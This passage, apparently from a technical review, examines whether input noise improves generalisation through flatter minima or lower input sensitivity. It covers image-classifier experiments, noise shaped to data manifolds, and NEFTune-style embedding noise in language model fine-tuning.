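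The factor n^(1/k) appears because stability limits an average over the training examples, while the bound depends on the example with the steepest gradient. With k = 1, a single example could have a squared gradient n times the average. Ma and Ying state that the bound tends to zero as n grows if the data have fewer than k dimensions. Even on a more generous count of dimensions, the Hessian trace alone would suffice only for one-dimensional data. Their proof uses flatness to bound the input gradients, then uses those gradients to bound the error, so it supports input sensitivity as the intermediate cause.

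Input sensitivity also has a scaling problem. Dinh and colleagues point out that preprocessing the inputs changes the input gradients without changing the predictions. Dividing all inputs by 10 and multiplying the first-layer weights by 10 makes the Jacobian ten times larger. This does not weaken MacDonald and colleagues' bound, because δ becomes ten times smaller. But stretching some input directions more than others changes which directions count most. Comparing input Jacobians therefore makes sense only for networks that use the same preprocessing.

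### What predicted the generalisation gap in experiments

MacDonald and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the input Jacobian and the generalisation gap in the same networks. Their weight-decay experiment confirmed Granziol's finding in ResNet18. The network trained without weight decay had the flattest minimum, with almost zero sharpness, but it also had a large Jacobian and a relatively large generalisation gap. In this experiment, the Jacobian was a better guide to generalisation than sharpness was.

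To test the effects of learning rate and batch size, they trained the residual network and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five runs per setting. They stopped each run at the same low training loss, which makes the comparison fairer than stopping after a fixed number of steps. Larger learning rates generally gave lower sharpness, a smaller Jacobian and a smaller gap. At the lower learning rates, larger batches typically raised all three. These results fit both explanations, because sharpness and the Jacobian moved together.

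The exception was the residual network at the highest learning rate, 0.1, where larger batches lowered the Jacobian but widened the generalisation gap on both data sets. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian varied more between training points in these networks, so its values at those points underestimated the function's steepness. Their bound allows for this variation, but they did not measure it. Without that measurement, the same explanation could apply to almost any case where the Jacobian fails to predict the gap.

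Like sharpness, the Jacobian can miss steep changes in the function when a classifier is very confident. In MacDonald and colleagues' long run without label smoothing, the Jacobian of the predicted probabilities collapsed at the training points along with the sharpness, even though the function still had to change steeply somewhere to separate the classes.

In a comparison of label smoothing, augmentation, mixup and SAM, the Jacobian correlated better with the generalisation gap than sharpness did for every method. However, its correlation with the gap was weaker for strong augmentation and mixup.

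The most relevant experiment for input noise added a penalty on the input Jacobian while training at a low learning rate. As the penalty became stronger, both the Jacobian and the generalisation gap shrank. A penalty on the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, which acts on flatness more directly, also reduced both. The first result is good evidence that lowering input sensitivity can improve generalisation. The second fits the view that flatness helps by making the function smoother, but it doesn't rule out a separate benefit from flatness.

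### Corrupted and adversarial images

Yoo and Yoon tested whether flatter minima also make image classifiers more robust. They used common corruptions (such as blur, fog and compression) and adversarial attacks, which search for the small change to an image that most disrupts the classifier's prediction. On CIFAR, their L2 attack limits the length of the change to 0.5, and their L∞ attack limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255.

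AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix, the three augmentations that flattened the minima on CIFAR-10, also reduced the error on corrupted images there, from 30.5% with ordinary training to 15.2%, 19.7% and 10.6% respectively. Error under the L2 attack fell from 77.7% to between 65.2% and 76.3%. Error under the L∞ attack rose slightly, from 98.5% to at least 99.5%, but this exception matters little because ordinarily trained networks already misclassified nearly every image.

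The results on tinyImageNet are harder to dismiss. The same three augmentations gave flatter minima on all three of Yoo and Yoon's measures, yet error under a weaker L2 attack was 61.1%, 58.9% and 63.6% with them, compared with 57.9% without them. PixMix scored best or joint best of the three on every flatness measure but was the least robust to this attack.

Flatness did not predict accuracy on clean images any better. DeepAugment had by far the best PAC-Bayes score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its accuracy was 9.3 and 15.6 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

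Of their methods, adversarial training comes closest to reducing input sensitivity directly, because it trains the network on images altered to increase its loss. The CIFAR-100 results below show the three flatness scores (lower is flatter) and three error rates.

| Training | PAC-Bayes | LPF | ε-sharpness | Corruption error | L2 attack error | L∞ attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 179.92 | 2.37 | 8.98 | 59.05% | 98.72% | 99.94% |
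| Adversarial | 207.90 | 2.95 | 20.81 | 52.50% | 89.28% | 98.42% |
| AugMix | 155.74 | 1.87 | 8.35 | 42.64% | 92.78% | 99.67% |
| Adversarial and AugMix | 161.89 | 2.11 | 10.34 | 44.03% | 88.60% | 99.75% |

Adversarial training led to a sharper minimum than ordinary training on every measure, but the network was more robust on every test. Greater robustness therefore doesn't require a flatter minimum. Yoo and Yoon conjecture that the flat region after adversarial training is too small to protect against large changes such as corruptions. This would fit the lower corruption error after adding AugMix, but not adversarial training's improvement over ordinary training, whose minimum was even flatter.

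### Which explanation suits input noise

A network's error on new data depends only on the function it computes. Input sensitivity is a property of that function but flatness is not, so flatness can help only by influencing which function training produces. Training on noisy inputs penalises sensitivity directly, and the effect of the noise on flatness is uncertain.

Linear regression shows that noise can help without any change in flatness. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the three training inputs are again −1, 0 and 1, but each label now has a random error of variance 1. The fitted slope has a mean squared error of 0.50. Input noise with σ = 0.5 multiplies the fitted slope by about 0.73, which lowers this error to 0.34. The Hessian of the clean loss is the same in both cases, so flatness can't explain the improvement. If the labels had no errors, the same noise would make the fitted slope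 less accurate, so a less sensitive function isn't always better.

For deep networks, the evidence is less direct but also favours input sensitivity as the explanation. In the MNIST experiments of Rifai and colleagues, noise and a direct Jacobian penalty lowered the test error by almost the same amount. MacDonald and colleagues' penalty experiment also supports this explanation. Neither result excludes a contribution from flatness, because lowering the Jacobian may also have changed the sharpness. A test for that contribution would need to compare networks that differ in sharpness but have similar input sensitivity, both at the training points and between them. If the flatter networks still did better, sharpness would reflect some useful property of the function other than input sensitivity.

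## Choosing the noise: size, direction and use in language models

Anyone training with input noise has to decide how much to add. The earlier example of a straight line with a true slope of 1, fitted to three labels with random errors of variance 1, shows the trade-off. Input noise of variance σ² multiplies the fitted slope by c = 1/(1 + 1.5σ²), and the mean squared error of the slope becomes ½c² + (1 − c)². Adding noise shrinks the first term, which comes from the label errors, but increases the second, which comes from flattening the true slope.

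| Noise σ | Average fitted slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.74 |

Noise of 0.1 changes almost nothing, and noise of 2 is worse than none. The best noise variance in this example is exactly one third of the variance of the label errors, so no single σ suits every data set.

In classification, too much noise erases small regions. Suppose an example with label +1 lies at 0, between two examples with label −1 at −1 and 1. The best function on the noisy data is the weighted mean of the labels. Its value at 0 is 0.999 for σ = 0.25 and 0.57 for σ = 0.5. Above σ = 0.85 the value is negative, so even a perfectly trained network would misclassify the example at 0.

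The distance between classes, rather than the total length of the noise vector, limits how large σ can be. Rifai and colleagues got their best results on handwritten digits with σ = 0.1. In an image of 784 pixels, this noise vector is about 2.8 long, but it typically moves the image only 0.1 towards any particular other image.

*Staying on the Manifold* reports experiments on small networks learning functions on curved surfaces, with noise variances spanning at least four orders of magnitude. The test loss was less sensitive to the variance when the noisy inputs stayed on the surface than when they could leave it.

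### Which directions the noise should take

Noise with covariance matrix Σ gives the slope penalty ½gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Equal noise in every coordinate (Σ = σ²I) penalises slope equally in every direction, including those in which the answer should change. Suppose the label equals the first of two unrelated inputs, each with variance 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 on both inputs lowers the useful slope from 1 to 0.8. Noise on the second input alone leaves the useful slope at 1 and still discourages the network from using the irrelevant input. The brain-to-speech decoder mentioned at the start follows the same logic by using noise shaped like recorded artefacts.

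Another approach chooses the direction of the noise according to the shape of the data. Many researchers think that natural data lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If the manifold has d dimensions and the space has D, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, a share d/D of its mean squared length runs along the manifold. For a 30-dimensional manifold in the space of CIFAR images, which have 3,072 pixel values, that share is about 1%. Nearly all the noise therefore pushes the image off the manifold, towards inputs that the network is unlikely to receive in use.

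*Staying on the Manifold* proposes three kinds of noise that avoid this:

1. Tangent noise starts with an ordinary Gaussian draw and removes the part perpendicular to the surface. What remains points along the flat plane that touches the surface at the training input.
2. Geodesic noise takes the same tangent vector and bends it onto the surface. The noisy copy lies at the end of a geodesic, locally the shortest path, with the same starting direction and length.
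3. Brownian noise takes many small random steps along the surface, for a total time of σ².

A circle of radius 1 shows the difference between tangent and geodesic steps. A tangent step of length 0.1 ends 0.005 outside the circle, but a tangent step of length 1 ends 0.41 outside it. A geodesic step of either length stays on the circle.

For a network that fits its data exactly, the penalty from tangent noise is ½σ²‖g_T‖², where g_T is the part of the gradient along the surface. A steep slope perpendicular to the surface adds nothing to this penalty.

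In the experiments, networks with 64 units per layer learned a function from 200 points on a surface in three dimensions (40 for the deformed sphere). The table gives each method's error at its best noise variance, relative to training without noise and averaged over five runs.

| Surface | Equal noise | Tangent | Geodesic | Brownian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squeezed sphere | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
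| Deformed sphere | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Thick ring | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Thin ring | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Swiss roll | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Only the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, shows a clear effect. Its standard errors are 0.06 or 0.07 for the three shaped kinds of noise and 0.18 for the baseline. On the other surfaces, the differences are about the size of the standard errors or smaller.

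The result on the Swiss roll more likely comes from the size of the noise than from the slopes it penalises. On a rolled-up sheet, a large enough step off the surface lands near the next turn of the spiral, where the correct answer is different. Geodesic and Brownian noise follow the surface, so they can be large without jumping between turns. The penalty formula doesn't explain the result. Equal noise penalises the slope along the surface just as tangent noise does, and also penalises the perpendicular slope. A flexible network can set the perpendicular slope to zero without changing any prediction on the surface, so the extra penalty should do no harm.

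These methods need a description of the surface. The experiments used a formula, but for photographs one would have to estimate the surface from the data. The published tests cover at most three dimensions.

### Noise or a direct penalty on the Jacobian

Another way to reduce input sensitivity is to compute the Jacobian penalty and add it to the loss. This generally takes one backward pass per output, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 passes per example. Training then has to differentiate the result with respect to the weights. Adding noise only requires generating random numbers, but each draw gives a poor estimate of the penalty. If g is the gradient of an output with respect to the input and ξ is Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of (g·ξ)² is √2 times its mean.

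Rifai and colleagues found that noise and the penalty gave almost the same accuracy on MNIST and on a version with only black and white pixels. On the black-and-white version, the error was 2.01% without regularisation, 1.70% with noise and 1.65% with the penalty. Weight decay raised the error to 2.20%, so it is not a substitute for either method. ReLU networks seemed to gain less from noise than from the penalty.

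Rifai and colleagues also proposed a method that puts noise inside the penalty. The network sees the clean input when it computes the error and a noisy input when it computes the Jacobian, so the loss for one example is

(f(x) − y)² + λ‖g(x + ξ)‖².

Averaging the second part over small noise gives approximately

λ‖g‖² + λσ²‖H‖² + λσ² g·∇(∇²f),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the input, ‖H‖² is the sum of its squared entries and ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the input. (The paper prints twice this weight on the middle term, but f(x) = x² confirms the weight shown here.) The middle term penalises bending, so the slope has to stay low around each training point and not just at it. The last term can have either sign, but it vanishes where the slope is zero.

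Ordinary input noise also penalises bending, but only at order σ⁴, and it ties the strength of that penalty to that of the slope penalty. Here λ sets the strength of the slope penalty, and σ adjusts that of the bending penalty. The method never computes H, so it takes little more computation than the Jacobian penalty alone. On the black-and-white digits, combining noise with the Jacobian penalty lowered the error to 1.51%. The gains are small. On ordinary MNIST, the combination classified 12 more test images correctly than the penalty alone.

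A compromise that takes less computation is to compare the network's responses to two versions of the same input. *Tied-Augment* (Kurtulus, Li and colleagues, 2023) penalises the squared distance between the two versions' features, which are the activations that enter the final layer. If one version is clean and the other has small Gaussian noise, the average penalty is about σ² times the sum of the squared entries of the features' Jacobian. The penalty doesn't use the label, so Bishop's curvature term doesn't arise. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 30% longer, whereas SAM doubles the computation.

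Their experiments used image augmentations instead of Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the accuracy of a small residual network from 94.9% to 95.5% with crops and flips, and from 95.8% to 96.9% with RandAugment. Kurtulus and colleagues also beat ordinary augmentation on the CIFAR data sets by reversing the sign of the penalty, which pushes the features of the two versions apart, so lower sensitivity can't be the whole reason for the gains there.

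### Noise on the embeddings of a language model

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nobody can add 0.1 to a word. But the model's first step turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a trainer can add noise to that. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, did so during instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests from examples of requests and answers. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per embedding, each training step works as follows:

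1. Look up the embeddings of all the tokens.
2. Draw L × d random numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply them by α/√(Ld) and add them to the embeddings. The trainer chooses α, usually 5, 10 or 15.
4. Compute the loss against the unchanged answer and update the weights as usual.

The rule gives each coordinate a noise variance of σ² = α²/(3Ld). The noise vector for the whole text then has length about α/√3, or 2.9 for α = 5, however long the text is. The noise on each token therefore has a standard deviation 2.8 times as large in a 64-token text as in a 512-token text. When the noise is small, it changes the loss on average by about α²/6 times the mean second derivative of the loss over all the embedding coordinates.

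Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on Alpaca, a data set of machine-written requests and answers. They tested it with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-2-7B won 29.79% of the comparisons when fine-tuned without noise and 64.69% when fine-tuned with it. With each of three other fine-tuning data sets, adding noise raised the win rate by 7.5 to 9.3 percentage points.

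The size of the gain depends on the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge instead of GPT-4, the gain on Alpaca was from 48.26% to 62.55%. Jain and colleagues also picked the best of three noise levels using ChatGPT's scores on the same requests, which slightly inflates the method's results.

Their sweeps of α, all judged by ChatGPT, show a steep rise at first and then little pattern. The last five rows use QLoRA, which compresses the model and trains only small added matrices.

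| Model and data | No noise | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, Alpaca | 48.26 | 62.55 | 61.18 | 61.86 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 62.55 | 67.58 | 65.59 | 66.58 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, OpenPlatypus | 57.20 | 60.99 | 60.62 | 61.74 |
| QLoRA, 7B, Alpaca | 26.71 | 31.43 | 28.57 | 29.01 |
| QLoRA, 7B, Evol-Instruct | 52.80 | 56.96 | 54.84 | 57.27 |
| QLoRA, 13B, Alpaca | 31.99 | 38.20 | 41.55 | 42.17 |
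| QLoRA, 13B, Evol-Instruct | 56.96 | 60.99 | 61.30 | 57.39 |
| QLoRA, LLaMA-1-30B, Alpaca | 41.06 | 41.12 | 43.11 | 41.99 |

With 805 requests, the sampling error of one win rate is about 1.7 points, so most differences between noise levels are too small to mean much. None of these levels is large enough to move a token's embedding closer to a different token. Jain and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the embeddings of 5,200 Alpaca examples and finding the token nearest to each noisy embedding. No token changed up to α = 15, and some began to change at α = 25.

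### Longer answers and independent tests

Models trained with NEFTune write much longer answers, and AlpacaEval's judges tend to prefer long ones. On Alpaca, the average answer from LLaMA-2-7B grew from 375 characters to 1,062. To test whether length explains the gain, Jain and colleagues got longer answers from a LLaMA-1 model trained without noise, either by asking for them or by blocking the token that ends an answer.

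| LLaMA-1-7B trained on Alpaca | Win rate (GPT-4) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 32.36% | 375 |
| No noise, early ending blocked | 38.58% | 1,111 |
| No noise, asked for a long answer | 44.84% | 614 |
| No noise, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.01% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 61.99% | 1,058 |

They conclude that length alone can't account for the improvement. The row with forced length supports this, although a model that can't stop when it has finished will often pad its answer. But the last request recovered just over half of the gain with answers little more than half as long as NEFTune's, so a tendency to give fuller answers could explain a large part of the effect.

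Human annotators favored NEFTune less strongly than GPT-4 did. In a blind comparison of 140 pairs of answers, the annotators, who were the NEFTune paper's own authors, preferred the NEFTune answer 88 times and the other answer 30 times, with 22 draws. That is a win rate of 74.6% without the draws, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

Independent tests found smaller gains. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples with long, polished answers, so the models already wrote at length without noise. Adding NEFTune raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval from 6.00% to 7.88% and made its answers only 4% longer. This is better evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from longer answers, but NEFTune added only 0.20 points to Mistral-7B's win rate and 0.32 to LLaMA-2-13B's. On MT-Bench,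 which scores answers from 1 to 10, two of the three models improved slightly and LLaMA-2-13B got slightly worse.

Tests with checkable answers don't need a judge. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, gave fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B models 64 attempts at each mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. NEFTune raised the share solved from 76.6% to 78.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME competition, a gain of only three problems. It made no difference on the 2025 AIME. Scores on four programming benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem, rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Jain and colleagues found no change on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) also describes the method as bringing no gains there.

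Jain and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from copying the wording, format and length of the training answers, so it draws more on what it learned before fine-tuning. The model trained with noise had a higher training loss when measured without noise, and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction data set. Its answers to training requests also overlapped less with the training answers.

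The results in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. NEFTune beat ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on Alpaca, but LoRA (small added matrices without the compression) beat NEFTune without using noise. LoRA also changed the model's predictions far less than full fine-tuning did. Part of NEFTune's advantage may therefore come from limiting damage that LoRA avoids. Practitioners also combine the two, as in *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026), which trains a model to label companies, dates and sums of money in financial text.

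### Successors to NEFTune

In *SymNoise*, Yadav and Singh (2023) train on two copies of each text, one with the noise added and one with the same noise subtracted. Every noise entry is +1 or −1 before scaling. They report a 69.04% win rate for LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, compared with the 64.69% published for NEFTune.

The stated aim is to regulate the function's curvature by making its outputs at x + ε and x − ε equal. But any parabola centred on x meets this condition, however sharply it bends, so the condition restricts slope, not curvature. The comparison with NEFTune also changes several things at once, any of which could account for the 4-point difference. Entries of ±1 have three times the variance of NEFTune's uniform entries at the same α, each update uses twice as many noisy texts, and pairing a draw with its negative cancels much of the residual effect.

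PRISM adds noise only to the embeddings of a few special tokens, and keeps adding it when the model is in use, so that different draws produce different answers. Its training data contain several valid answers to each request. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that uses the noise to choose among these answers has the same average loss as one that ignores the noise. This is wrong for their training objective, because it draws the noise and the answer independently. With two equally common answers, a model that ignores the noise and gives each a probability of ½ has an average loss of 0.69. If the noise instead determines which answer gets a probability of 0.9 and which gets 0.1, the average loss is 1.20. On average, training therefore still favours low sensitivity to the noise.

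However, noise during use made the answers more varied. When a 7-billion-weight Qwen model wrote stories, noise raised the diversity score from 37.7 to 41.4 and the quality score from 45.4 to 51.0. The argument about average loss can't explain either increase.

### Has anyone tested the flatness account in language models?

Noise on embeddings could flatten minima more directly than noise on pixels, because embeddings are weights as well as inputs. The model looks them up in a table that full fine-tuning adjusts. If no token occurs twice in a text, noise on its embeddings has the same averaged effect as weight noise on the table, so it directly penalises the table's share of the Hessian trace. (When a token repeats, NEFTune disturbs each occurrence separately, whereas weight noise would move them together.) However, the table holds only about 2% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, and a lower trace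 there is little evidence of flatness in the other 98%. Jain and colleagues also found that NEFTune kept most of its gain when they froze the table, with a win rate of 61.06% instead of 62.55%.

No published study seems to have measured the sharpness of a language model trained with and without NEFTune. The *PRISM* paper derives a penalty on the Hessian trace with respect to the embeddings and describes it as penalising "high-curvature regions of the loss landscape", but it reports no measurement of curvature. Two related arguments don't fill the gap:

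- *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that noise in the hidden layers changes the average loss by at most a constant times the noise variance. This holds for any sufficiently smooth loss, so it doesn't show that training with noise makes the constant smaller.
- *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that penalising changes in the output lowers sharpness with respect to both prompt embeddings and weights. The argument starts from a penalty that reduces both sets of derivatives, so it doesn't derive flatness in the weights from smoothness in the inputs.

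Researchers have studied input sensitivity a little more. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that training language models on noisy text can reshape their response to such noise, but it doesn't examine the weights either. Researchers who want flat minima in fine-tuning tend to perturb the weights rather than the inputs, as *Flat-LoRA* (2024) does.

The computation required is no longer a good reason for the gap. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) introduces critical sharpness, which takes fewer than ten forward passes to compute and reproduces the main known behaviour of the Hessian's sharpness during training. The paper applies it to models with 7 billion weights, the size that Jain and colleagues used most. But a comparison of sharpness would need to account for the model's confidence, because NEFTune lowers the probability the model assigns to its training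 answers, and under cross-entropy that alone can make a minimum look sharper.
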